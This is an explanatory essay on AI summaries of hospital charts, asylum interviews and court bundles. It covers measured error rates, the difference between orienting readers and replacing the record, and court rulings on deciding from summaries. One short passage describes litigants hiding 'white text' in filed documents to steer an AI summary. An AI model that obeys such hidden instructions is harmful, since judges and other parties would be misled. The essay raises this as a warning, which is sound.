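# Should AI Summarise Medical, Legal and Criminal-Justice Records, and Under What Standards?

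## What an AI summary is and how it can go wrong

An AI summary is a shorter account of one or more documents, written by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Professionals have long condensed records for one another: a junior doctor writes up a hospital stay for the family doctor, a police officer boils a case file down for the prosecutor. Software now does some of this work. The documents it starts from, whether a patient's chart, an interview transcript or a case file, are the source record. The main uses are:

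- Hospital course summaries: the part of a discharge letter that tells the next clinician what happened during a stay.
- Chart review before a visit: a digest of past notes for a doctor about to see the patient.
- Asylum interviews: a short account of the transcript for the official who will decide the claim.
- Court bundles: a digest of the documents that the parties file for a hearing.
- Evidence schedules: a list of the items in a case with a line or two on each.
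- Police reports: a case summary for the prosecutor, or a witness statement drawn from an interview.

American hospitals already use AI summary tools. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) names three: the chart summaries in Epic's records software, Stanford's ChatEHR and Penn Medicine's Chart Hero. Policing is at an earlier stage. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen tasks that police in England and Wales could give to language models, many already in trials.

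### From record to summary

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Epic's tool, which ten physicians tried at UC San Diego Health in 2024. It ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from March 2023, and is well behind what hospitals can buy today. But its simple design shows where information can be lost or changed between the record and the summary.

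Someone has to choose the documents before the model reads anything. The San Diego tool drew on hospital discharge summaries and on physicians' notes from clinics and the emergency department, so a fact recorded only in the nursing notes could not appear in the summary. Newer designs also use only a selection of the record. *EHRSummarizer* (2026) describes one that retrieves a targeted part of the chart and can label each area as empty, unavailable, failed or never queried. Without these labels, a summary that lists no allergies could mean that the patient has none or that the tool never checked.

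The model can also take in only so much text at once. Engineers measure this limit, the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The San Diego tool had 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together, or about twenty pages by the ratio in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* (200,000 tokens to about 500 pages). One physician complained that the limit had confined the summary to two notes. Systems differ in how they handle text beyond the limit. The one in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Evidence Localization in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (2026) cut it off, so a patient's earlier history could be lost.

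Context windows have grown enormously since then, and several current Claude models accept a million tokens. But a model that accepts a long text may not use it well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens. Overall scores were on average 24% lower across that whole range than across inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with drops for individual models ranging from 8.5% to 60.5%. Finding specific facts was among the abilities that declined most. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because *ATLAS* left out open-ended summarising for lack of a reliable way to score it.

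Earlier models tended to overlook material in the middle of a long input, but this worry has faded. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested question answering by placing the document with the answer at different positions among twenty. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only about two percentage points, compared with eight for a very small model. For summaries, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group's tweets came first.

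The model receives an instruction, called the prompt, along with the documents. The San Diego tool used the same prompt for every department, although emergency physicians and family doctors look for different things in a chart. Kahl and colleagues think this probably explains some of the gaps that users reported. Models also don't always follow the prompt. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, told GPT-4 to add nothing that was not in the note, but it still added follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged.

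Requests about length can fail too. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four openly available models summarise texts of between 2,000 and 98,000 tokens. The input grew 48-fold but the summaries grew only about threefold, and asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one hardly changed this. The summaries fell from nearly half the length of the original for the shortest texts to 3% for the longest. The largest commercial models may follow such instructions better. Still, the test shows how a tool that works well on a short file can leave out far more of a long one while producing summaries of similar length.

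A document can also contain instructions to the AI that summarises it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, warns judges about "white text", words that a party hides in a document so that a computer will read them but a person will not, for instance by making them white on a white page. A litigant could use white text to try to steer a summary of the evidence.

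The model then writes the summary piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of what came before, so smooth prose is no sign that the content is right. Williams and colleagues used notes from which software had removed identifying details and sometimes, by mistake, medical ones. GPT-4 filled one of these gaps with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine.

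How much can go wrong at this point depends on the type of summary. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) separates extractive summaries, which consist of passages copied from the source, from abstractive ones, which contain new wording. The clinical-trial system above made extractive summaries by keeping every sentence that mentioned a medical problem and discarding the rest. This method cannot invent a sentence, but it can drop one that names only a drug, or copy "patient reports chest pain" without the next line, which traces the pain to a pulled muscle. Language models mostly write abstractive summaries. Much of the appeal of these summaries is that they can merge five repetitive notes into one clear line, but any such rewriting can change the meaning.

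Summarising a conversation can introduce its own kinds of error. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) lists several, including words attributed to the wrong speaker, turns in the wrong order and a distorted viewpoint. Such errors matter in a police or asylum interview, where who said what and when may be the evidence itself.

An AI summary can also vary from one run to the next. When Cim and colleagues ran the same text and prompt ten times, they got ten different summaries, and the differences tended to be larger for longer texts. Two officials who summarise the same file with the same tool and prompt may therefore read different accounts of it.

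Some tools add a final check. One kind links each statement to its source passage, which makes the summary traceable and quicker to check, but a linked statement can still be wrong. In a failure case from *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), a model's linked summary credited "the judges" with an evaluation that appeared nowhere in the source. Another kind uses a second model to compare the summary with the record. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of this check on notes of medical consultations, each with one planted error, and measured how reliably the checker rated the flawed note below a clean copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement and 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

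Fox and colleagues got better results by making the checker list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, though even the more sensitive of their two methods flagged only 37% of the notes with something missing. Lin and colleagues instead trained a model on thousands of clinician-written summaries, so that it learned which sentences doctors tend to carry over, and had it flag any such sentences missing from an AI summary. This costs only 3 to 13 cents a summary, but the model is unlikely to flag information that doctors routinely left out.

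### Omission, fabrication and distortion

Take an invented hospital record:

> Mrs A, 71. Came in 3 March with cough and fever. Face swelled after penicillin in 2019. X-ray: possible pneumonia, right lung. Also 8 mm nodule, left lung; needs CT scan in three months. Gave doxycycline. No fever since 5 March. Home 6 March.

An omission is something material in the source record that the summary leaves out:

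> Mrs A, 71, came in with cough and fever. An X-ray showed possible pneumonia in the right lung. She took doxycycline and went home on 6 March without fever. Her face swelled after penicillin in 2019.

The nodule has gone, and the scan with it. A fabrication, which many writers call a hallucination, is a statement that the source record does not support:

> Mrs A, 71, came in with cough and fever. An X-ray showed possible pneumonia in the right lung and an 8 mm nodule in the left, which needs a CT scan in three months. The hospital has booked the scan for 4 June. She took doxycycline and went home on 6 March without fever. Her face swelled after penicillin in 2019.

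Nobody booked anything. A distortion has a basis in the source record but changes its meaning, for example its severity, certainty or date:

> Mrs A, 71, came in with cough and fever. An X-ray showed pneumonia in the right lung and an 8 mm nodule in the left, which needs a CT scan in three months. She took doxycycline and went home on 6 March without fever. Her face swelled after penicillin in 2019.

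This summary leaves out the word "possible", so a doctor who sees Mrs A's cough return may take the first diagnosis as settled. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found that this kind of change is common. Three models turned roughly two in five of the findings they kept into definite statements, and prompting them to preserve doubt only partly helped. Summaries can also change how severe a condition sounds. A physician in San Diego found that a summary described a heart-valve narrowing as moderate when the cardiology note had called it severe.

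All three summaries of Mrs A's stay also leave out the day her fever ended, and no one would mind. Every summary leaves things out. An omission, fabrication or distortion is a material error if it could change what a competent reader decides. People will disagree about borderline cases, since a surgeon and a social worker need different facts from the same chart.

Not all researchers use these labels, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Williams and colleagues call an error an inaccuracy if the original note contains the correct value, and a hallucination if it doesn't. Their "inaccuracy" is close to what distortion means here. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, an evaluation of summaries for newborns in intensive care, uses omission, unsupported assertion and contradiction. A review, *Large language models in healthcare*, counts a clinically consequential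 omission as a type of hallucination.

Suppose Mrs A's family doctor sees only the summary. The doctor can ring the hospital about the invented appointment, or Mrs A may mention that she has heard nothing about a scan. The doctor could also check "pneumonia" against the X-ray report, although such an ordinary word gives little reason to. But the summary contains nothing to query about the missing nodule, because an omission, as Fox and colleagues put it, "leaves no text to point at". Fixed headings help a little, since a blank under "allergies" is visible, but no heading will prompt a doctor to ask about a nodule that nobody has mentioned. To find an omission, a reader needs the source record, a memory of the consultation, or access to the patient. Physicians with one of these may do quite well. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which reviewing physicians caught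 omissions about as often as other errors.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

The same mistake in the minutes of a staff meeting could be corrected with an email. A setting is high-stakes when an error can do serious harm, the harm is hard to undo, and the person harmed did not choose the tool. Mrs A did not choose her hospital's software, and the nodule may have grown by the time anyone finds it. An asylum seeker sent back to a dangerous country may never get a second hearing.

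Calder and colleagues describe a hypothetical criminal case in which a language model adds a detail to a witness statement. The statement feeds into the MG5, the form on which police in England and Wales summarise a case before the decision to charge. The defence lawyer advises the client partly on the basis of those papers, and the client pleads guilty. Because there is no trial, nobody questions the witness in court, and the prosecutor may rely on the case summary at sentencing. The detail could then affect the risk assessment and, later, parole. Guilty pleas are common. According to official figures that Calder and colleagues cite, 73% of cases in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court end in one.

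### Orientation and replacement

A summary can orient people in a record they are going to read, much as a table of contents does, or it can replace the record, so that they decide from the summary alone. Most of the disagreement about AI summaries in medicine and law is about replacement. If a summary omits a fact, readers who go on to the file lose some time but can still find it there, whereas readers who rely on the summary alone decide without it.

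The English judicial guidance lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task for AI, but it also tells judges that they "must always read the underlying documents".

Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *ClinTraceBench*, give some idea of how much accuracy can be lost when a summary replaces the full record. They turned real hospital data on 385 patients into histories covering several visits, and put 6,271 questions to four models. The models answered 63 to 71% correctly with the full history, but only 46 to 50% with a 500-token summary in its place. On questions asking for a laboratory value on a given date, accuracy fell from around 80% to around 35%. The summary was also weak on questions that required comparison across visits, and doubling its length did not fix this. The experiment tested models rather than doctors, who would seldom need most of those laboratory values.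 But the summaries, like any that replace a record, were written before anyone knew what the questions would be.

The same summary can be a guide to the bundle or a substitute for it, depending on whether the judge goes on to read the bundle. A rule about the tool alone therefore cannot prevent the summary from becoming a substitute. Kahl and colleagues advise physicians to treat AI summaries as a starting point "when time is short", and not as a replacement for reviewing the chart. But physicians who are short of time are also the least likely to open the chart.

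## The case for using AI summaries

Many people who act on long records only have time to read part of them. Supporters of AI summaries therefore argue that the summaries should be compared with this partial reading, not with a careful study of the whole file. They add that delay and exhaustion also cause harm, and that a machine can catch things a human reader has missed.

### Records too large to read

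Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia made the argument from volume in a lecture and two judgments, all within one week of August 2026. Lee's judgment in *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited* (2026) concerns a class action against a failed investment company and several others, including the accountants Ernst & Young. The applicants had filed about 1,400 pages just to set out their case. Four of the respondents had together spent A$8.2 million on legal costs, and none had yet filed evidence. Lee did not yet know what this money had paid for, so he did not call the spending unnecessary.

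A determined lawyer could read 1,400 pages, but Lee wrote that no human being could sensibly take in the business documents behind them by reading them all. Solicitors therefore already cut such material down by running searches, labelling documents by topic (which lawyers call coding), drawing up chronologies with the barristers and picking out a small set for trial. A document that the searches miss may never reach the judge. In his lecture *All the Right Notes* (2026), Lee mentions a dispute in which lawyers had apparently run more than 132 combinations of searches, amid claims that much simpler ones would have worked better.

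The second case is about scattered records more than long ones. Lee's judgment in *Rogers v McDonald's Australia Ltd (AI-use)* (2026) concerns restaurant managers who say they worked before and after their rostered shifts without pay. To test this, the parties need rosters, clock-in times, job classifications and pay rates, which are kept in different places and formats. Lawyers told Lee that assembling such records in earlier cases had involved "vast" expenditure, and he was reluctant to repeat that without first asking whether there was a better way. Much of this work is matching data rather than summarising text.

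In both cases, Lee told the parties to discuss, with help from technology experts, whether AI was suitable for preparing the case, and to give the court a report or draft protocol by 6 November 2026. They had to consider uses including "preparing chronologies and summaries of primary documents". He did not order anyone to use AI, and he left the choice of product and method to the parties. The next hearing in the McDonald's case cannot take place before 7 December, and the trial should begin in early 2028.

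Both judgments separate organising information from judging it. Software may collect and condense the documents, but lawyers and judges must decide what matters and what the documents prove. In the McDonald's case Lee ruled out giving a machine "any substantive adjudicative task". He also set conditions for whatever method the parties propose:

- Readers can trace what the system produces back to the original documents.
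- The parties can find errors and challenge the result.
- Privileged and confidential material stays protected.
- People supervise the process.

In *Blue Sky* he added that the parties must remain free to bring their own evidence.

Organising documents is harder to separate from judging them than it seems. In the lecture, Lee describes judgment as the capacity "to distinguish the important from the merely available". But he also proposes a system that would go through all the documents in a case, write a chronology for the court and identify the documents that appear material to each disputed fact, which already involves deciding what is important. Lee answers that the chronology would be a starting point that either side could dispute or add to. Still, he would expect a party that departs from it to explain why, which would give the machine's selection an advantage.

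The argument from volume also applies only to some records. One person can read the transcript of an asylum interview, so the case for summarising it has to rest on something else, such as the time saved.

### Compared with what?

Hospital charts fall in between, because a doctor could read many of them in full but seldom has the time. Kahl and colleagues, who ran the San Diego trial, cite two studies that predate today's language models. One, from 2021, found that notes at an academic medical centre had grown 60% longer over a decade. The other, from 2020, covered 100 million patient visits and found that physicians spent more than five minutes reviewing each chart. For a doctor with twenty patients a day, that comes to over an hour and a half of reading a day.

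Even so, five minutes is not long enough to read a thick chart. This raises the question in the title of physician Isaac Kohane's 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have". A study could compare an AI summary with a human summary, a full reading of the record, or the hurried, partial reading that patients' records often get.

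Whether an AI summary looks better or worse can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 charts like the fictional Mrs A's each mention a lung nodule. A full reading would catch 98 of the nodules, an AI summary would include 90, and a five-minute skim would catch 70. The summary would therefore include eight fewer nodules than a full reading would catch, but 20 more than a skim would.

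Supporters compare AI summaries with a skim of the chart because skimming is what doctors do now. That comparison is reasonable for a doctor who would have skimmed, but wrong for one who read charts properly until summaries arrived. A hospital can tell which doctors are which only by observing how they read charts before and after it introduces summaries. The argument also needs accuracy figures for both the summary and the skim. The San Diego trial collected physicians' complaints about the summaries but did not measure what the same physicians would have missed without them.

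In court, the existing summaries are often chronologies that each side's lawyers write to suit their client. Lee would like judges to begin with a common chronology instead. This is an attractive feature of his plan, though a chronology written for neither side can still be wrong.

People without lawyers may hand the judge a mass of papers in which, as Lee describes it, ninety-nine hopeless propositions surround one that might succeed. He suggests a court-run tool that would ask these litigants what orders they want and which facts, law and evidence support them, then set out their case with links to their own papers. Lee would keep the original papers available and let litigants correct the result. He also insists that the system must not silently drop an argument because it looks weak. That condition may be the hardest to meet, because litigants who need the tool might not notice that an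 argument is missing.

### Delay and exhaustion

Careful reading takes time, and other people wait while it happens. The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, the highest in the series, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026). The ministry's *Access to justice* (2026) shows that the court completed 114,490 cases that year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take more than eight months even if no new cases arrived. The magistrates' courts, which handle less serious crime, had 380,230 open cases in June 2026, up from 223,577 at the end of 2019, according to the ministry's *Courts data* (2026).

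The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 Crown Court cases had been open for a year or more. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, says such delays place "extraordinary burdens" on victims, witnesses and defendants. Big civil cases add to the queue. Lee argues in his lecture that every week a court spends on huge volumes of documents is a week it cannot give to someone else, such as a small business owner whose livelihood depends on a prompt ruling or a person whose liberty is at stake.

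Long records also tire the people who read them. Kahl and colleagues list a lighter mental load and less physician burnout among the possible benefits of AI summaries. Hospital studies have begun to test for these benefits.

All of this depends on how much time a summary saves once someone has checked it. English judges must still read the underlying documents, so a summary helps them only if it makes that reading quicker. Saving time also does not always shorten people's waits. A court that is short of courtrooms or barristers could save thousands of hours of preparation and still hear cases no sooner. *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026) reports on a review which found that the justice system judges AI by operational efficiency and does not measure whether it helps people deal with their legal problems.

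### A second reader

A person can also read the record and form a view before looking at the AI summary. In the uses described so far, the summary comes first and the person relies on it or checks it. Suppose Mrs A's family doctor skims the hospital record and misses the nodule. If the summary lists it, the doctor goes back to the page. If the summary omits it too, Mrs A is no worse off than she would have been without the summary. If the summary includes a finding that isn't in the record, the doctor wastes a few minutes looking for it.

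Lee imagines a similar system for litigation, which would recognise documents that contradict the emerging chronology and identify gaps in it. For instance, a team that reads documents one at a time could easily miss that two directors who usually emailed each other daily sent nothing in the month before a company collapsed.

Using AI as a second reader is appealing because its mistakes do the least damage in that role, but there is reason to doubt that current tools are good at it. A second reader that compares a doctor's own note with the record has to notice what is missing, and the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were worst at this. Searching thousands of emails for a contradiction is a different task, and Lee offers no test of it.

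A second reader also saves no time, because a doctor who reads the chart and then the machine's list takes longer than one who reads only the chart. A hospital can buy a tool to reduce reading or to add a second reading, but it cannot claim both benefits for the same use. Busy doctors might also start to skip their own reading because the machine will do one anyway, which would leave the tool as the only reader. This would be a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and experiments on human review offer some evidence on whether people behave this way.

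### Plans for the courts

These arguments have persuaded some senior judges and ministers. Lee reports that in August 2026 Sir Geoffrey Vos, Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, urged lawyers and judges to embrace AI "wholeheartedly", including for summaries and chronologies. In a speech published that month, Vos presented cheaper and quicker justice as a matter of access to justice (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026).

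The British government announced "AI legal assistants" for the Crown Court on 9 June. Its press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), promised "legal professionals and staff" help with routine casework, including research and case analysis. It did not mention summaries, and the only new Crown Court tool it assigned to judges was for listing, which means deciding which cases to hear when. However, Scottish Legal News (2026), in *England: Judges to test AI assistants*, reported that judges would use the assistants, and that officials described them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents.

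New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the assistants as "yet to be developed", and the government said it would run trials in "highly controlled environments" before considering wider use. Separately, the courts service (HMCTS) had already piloted AI transcription and summarisation for judges, according to Family Law's *HMCTS sets out plans to accelerate responsible use of AI in courts*. In June, its plan for adopting AI (HMCTS, 2026) still listed case summarisation among the uses the service was exploring.

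By September the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, was using firmer language, saying that the Ministry of Justice was adopting "case summarisation tools for our judges" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). She did not say which judges had them or how well they worked. In October the judiciary published a position statement that allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions (Scottish Legal News, 2026, *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*).

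The forecasts of time saved have little evidence behind them. Ministers believe the Crown Court assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation. The most precise figure in the June press release, 18,750 days a year, is a projection for a different tool, which transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders. That tool's success would be weak evidence for summaries, because transcription spares an officer from typing up notes without anyone having to decide what to leave out.

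*Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, thinks AI can be invaluable for finding a way through vast quantities of material, particularly in complex fraud cases, but that ministers may be "disappointed" by the gains. He wants people to check AI material for "nuance, context and moral sensitivity" as well as accuracy, and wants courts to be open about using AI. Checking for nuance takes longer than checking names and dates, which may be one reason to expect smaller savings.

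### Why not hire more people or write less?

If overworked people are reading overlong records badly, the obvious remedies are more people and shorter records. Poor current practice is a reason to change something, but not by itself a reason to use AI. Scottish Legal News notes fears that the Crown Court assistants could replace investment in the courts, and the Law Society wants sustained funding and wider reform to reduce the backlog.

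The objection is strong in the Crown Court, where reading time is only one cause of delay. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly, October to December 2025* (2026) reports that 26% of listed Crown Court trials needed rescheduling, and better summaries cannot prevent delays caused by absent witnesses. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) notes that the backlog fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023. One quarter is not a trend, but the AI assistants cannot have caused this fall, because the government had not yet announced them.

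The objection is weaker in a case like *Blue Sky*. Lee argues that extra staff alone cannot sensibly solve a problem of that size, and the respondents' legal bills suggest what trying would cost. A court can limit the length of the parties' submissions, but not the length of emails a company sent ten years ago. Lee is also not relying on AI alone, since in the McDonald's case he had already appointed a facilitator to help the parties agree on facts and narrow the issues, and he reported considerable progress.

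Shorter records would help wherever people are still writing them. Lee concedes that people produced the bloated board papers, expert reports and submissions of modern litigation without AI. The San Diego tool could also have taken in more notes if they had been shorter. Easy summaries could even lead to longer records by removing a reason to be brief. AI is already lengthening some records. Lee cites a newspaper report that Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has received large volumes of AI-generated material with invented legal authorities and meritless arguments.

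Kohane's question therefore applies to the remedies as well as to current practice. A court considering a summary tool should compare it with the paralegals the same money would hire, and with a page limit, which costs almost nothing.

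## The case against letting AI choose what a decision-maker reads

The strongest opponents of AI summaries argue that whoever picks the facts a decision-maker will see has already decided part of the case. Supporters usually treat a summary as a way of organising a record before somebody judges it, but these opponents deny that organising and judging can be separated. If they are right, an AI summary can be a problem even when every statement in it is true.

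### Summarising as judging

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, has piloted a tool that uses GPT-4 to summarise interview transcripts for its caseworkers. *Automating the hostile environment*, by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, argues that summarising such cases "necessarily requires omission, simplification, and selection", and that the omissions may change outcomes in ways nobody can see or predict. The Home Office calls its tools aids, but Open Rights Group answers that they shape the information on which officials decide. It also complains that the Home Office refused a freedom of information request for the prompts, so outsiders can't see which facts the tool is instructed to keep.

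A companion tool summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. These notes are already summaries, so a caseworker who relies on the tool reads information that has been selected twice.

Some judges have a similar worry about their own work. Justice Emilios Kyrou (2026), who heads Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, told a judicial seminar in Canada that decision-makers who shared their decision-making function with an AI application would act inconsistently with their oath of office. He also argued that judging involves weighing values, which AI lacks. The Australian chief justices' guide to judicial conduct forbids judges to use generative AI for decision-making but permits "supportive uses", which, Kyrou points out, it does not define. Whether a judge may ask for a summary of the evidence therefore depends on whether summarising counts as support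 or as decision-making. The same question arises in Quebec, where new guidelines say AI cannot replace the assessment of evidence, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

Put together, these objections amount to an argument with five premises:

1. Decision-makers can weigh only the facts that reach them.
2. A summary leaves out most of the record, and whoever writes it chooses what stays.
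3. Choosing what stays means deciding what matters, which is part of judging the case.
4. Someone who reads only the summary cannot correct that choice, because the summary gives no sign of what is missing.
5. Judging the case is the job of a particular person, who may not hand it to a machine.

On this argument, nobody should decide a case from an AI summary alone. People could still use a summary to orient themselves in a record before reading it, although the summary may influence how they read it.

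The argument depends most on its third premise, which is easy to overstate. Leaving out the day Mrs A's fever ended was a choice too, but hardly a judgment on her case. But an asylum claim can depend on the kind of detail that a summary drops. Suppose an applicant gives two different dates for an arrest and later explains that she had confused two calendars. A summary with one date hides the discrepancy, and a summary with both dates but no explanation makes her look like a liar. Either way, much of the assessment of her credibility is over before the caseworker starts. The premise is close to literally true when people could reasonably disagree about which facts matter.

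One American judge is less wary. Writing in Judicature, a journal about the courts, the judge credits generative AI with a "unique ability to summarize text data" and describes using it for overviews of witness testimony, though it can struggle with some kinds of information. The judge also wanted to test it on drafting factual findings. The two tasks are similar, because an overview of what the witnesses established can read very much like a first draft of the findings.

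### What courts have said about deciding from summaries

Courts dealt with the fifth premise long before language models existed. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), agents who bought and sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees set by the Secretary of Agriculture. They alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or their arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Hughes compared the Secretary's duty to a judge's: "The one who decides must hear." The US Supreme Court sent the case back so that the agents could try to prove their allegation.

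But Hughes allowed the Secretary to delegate some of the work. Examiners could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it, as long as the official who decided the case considered and appraised the evidence behind the decision.

The case returned two years later, in the US Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938). By then the Secretary had testified. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had read parts of it to get the general idea. He had also read the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. He had then accepted 180 findings, with some changes to the rates, from the officials who had run the government's side of the case. The Court struck down his order because the agents never saw the proposed findings and so could not contest them. It saw no need to discuss how much of the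 evidence he had examined. It is much easier to prove whether the other side received a document than how carefully an official read it.

The agents' lawyers had also suggested that when the evidence supports competing conclusions, the subordinates who sift it should present both sides fairly rather than choose between them. The Court did not rule on this, but it would be a sensible requirement for any summary.

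The outcome of an Australian case depended on a fact that a summary left out. *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a case note in the Federal Law Review, describes how the mining company Peko-Wallsend had found a rich uranium deposit, Ranger 68, in an area subject to an Aboriginal land claim. At the public inquiry, the company was vague about the deposit's location. The commissioner recommended a grant that included the site, believing that most of the company's prospects lay outside the grant area. The company then told the government the true location. In 1983 a new minister approved the grant on the basis of a departmental summary that mentioned neither Ranger 68 nor the company's later submissions.

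The High Court of Australia unanimously ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that ministers may rely on summaries. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has not considered it, and the decision is unlawful whether or not the minister knew of the omission.

The most direct test of whether summarising a file amounts to judging it came in the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024). Joseph McQueen, an American with a partner and children in Australia, had lost his visa after criminal convictions and asked the government to restore it. The submissions and supporting papers came to 213 pages. Officials condensed his case into 13 pages and drafted 15 pages of reasons for refusing. The minister read only those two documents and refused, and the proof of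 his decision was a photograph of a ring binder open on someone's lap in a car.

In 2022 three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had ruled that this was unlawful, because the minister had chosen to decide the case personally and so had to consider what McQueen himself had written. They described such submissions as "an exercise in persuasion" by people who are already unlikely to succeed. A typed summary could not reproduce the effect of McQueen's handwriting, or of the repeated pleas from him and his partner. Merging repeated points into one clear line improves a summary of medical notes, but it removes some of a plea's force. The judges also held that relying entirely on a summary amounts to "an assessment of the worth of the representations by others", which closely matches the third premise.

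They also looked at the binder's layout. The first page had instructions on where the minister should record his decision, "sign here" tabs marked the places, and there was no advice to look at the originals. Software designers face the same choice when they decide whether a caseworker can approve a summary without opening the transcript.

The High Court unanimously reversed the ruling. A minister may read only a summary if the material is suitable for summarising and the summary is accurate and gives "a full account of the essential content". The judges did not doubt that the originals might leave a different impression, but they regarded the handwriting and the colour of the language as elaboration. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones added that the lower court was wrong to rule out the possibility that a summary could convey everything the minister needed. McQueen had to identify something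 important that the summary had left out, and he had not done so.

McClure and Theodorakakos, in a note for the Adelaide Law Review, prefer the lower court's view and think the High Court put administrative efficiency ahead of what Parliament intended. AUSPUBLAW's *Departmental advice in ministerial decision making* points to evidence that the minister "rubber stamped" his department's recommendation. McQueen could have asked a tribunal to reconsider the merits of an official's decision, but not of one the minister made personally.

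*McQueen* is a serious obstacle to the view that deciding from a summary is always improper, but it helps less in defending a particular summary, because that depends on whether the summary is accurate and full.

### Whether software can take the clerk's place

None of these cases involved AI, but Gibbs's rule about material omissions should easily extend to AI summaries, because it concerns what the minister failed to consider. It makes no difference to the company with the uranium deposit whether an official or a language model left that fact out of the summary.

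The permission to rely on summaries is harder to extend to AI, because the courts' reasons for it describe people. Hughes spoke of competent subordinates. The High Court in *McQueen* relied on an English judgment under which a department's collective knowledge and expertise count as the minister's own. A language model may be competent at summarising, but this needs testing on each kind of record and cannot be inferred from the model's place in a department.

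Another reason for letting ministers rely on summaries was the "press of ministerial business". A minister has a whole department to run, whereas an asylum caseworker's job is to decide claims, and the transcript is usually short enough for one person to read. In *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 case that the High Court of Australia discusses in *McQueen*, Chief Justice Black of the Federal Court said that even a minister could not leave all the reading to staff. They could group identical submissions or summarise technical documents, but for some submissions "nothing short of personal reading" would do. A first-hand account of persecution seems to be that kind of submission.

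Defenders of AI summaries can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that human clerks also choose what a decision-maker reads. Justice Brennan acknowledged this in Peko-Wallsend, where he accepted that a minister's view of a matter will largely reflect the department's. Courts have known and accepted for decades that the people who write summaries influence decisions. Opponents of AI summaries therefore have to explain why selection by software is worse.

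A minister can ask an official why something is missing from a brief and get an answer from a person who has read the file. A language model will also produce a fluent answer, but that answer may have little to do with how it produced the summary. Officials can also lose their jobs over a misleading brief. But an agency can test software in ways that it can't test a clerk, such as running it on a thousand old files and comparing the results with the records. It can also publish the software's instructions, though the Home Office withheld its prompts.

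The other main reply is that people can check a selection. Robert French, a former Chief Justice of Australia, has raised the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI tool reaches its result. Kyrou reports that French asked whether resolving a dispute with such a tool is any different from throwing dice. That is a fair question about a tool that decides disputes. A summary is easier to check, because anyone with access to the source record can compare the two without knowing how the model works.

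Someone has to read the whole record to be sure that a summary omits nothing material, and an office that does this every time saves little or no reading. The office can check a sample instead. A good result would show that the tool is usually reliable, but it would not assure an applicant whose file was not in the sample that her own summary is complete.

### The same fault in thousands of cases

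If a caseworker tends to miss something, only that caseworker's files are affected, but a flaw in a shared AI tool can affect everyone's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 caseworkers divide a set of asylum interviews equally, and that 300 of the applicants mention threats against a relative. If five caseworkers tend to overlook such threats, about 30 applicants are affected, whereas all 300 are affected if every caseworker relies on a tool that overlooks them. An appeal may not help if the tribunal uses the same tool.

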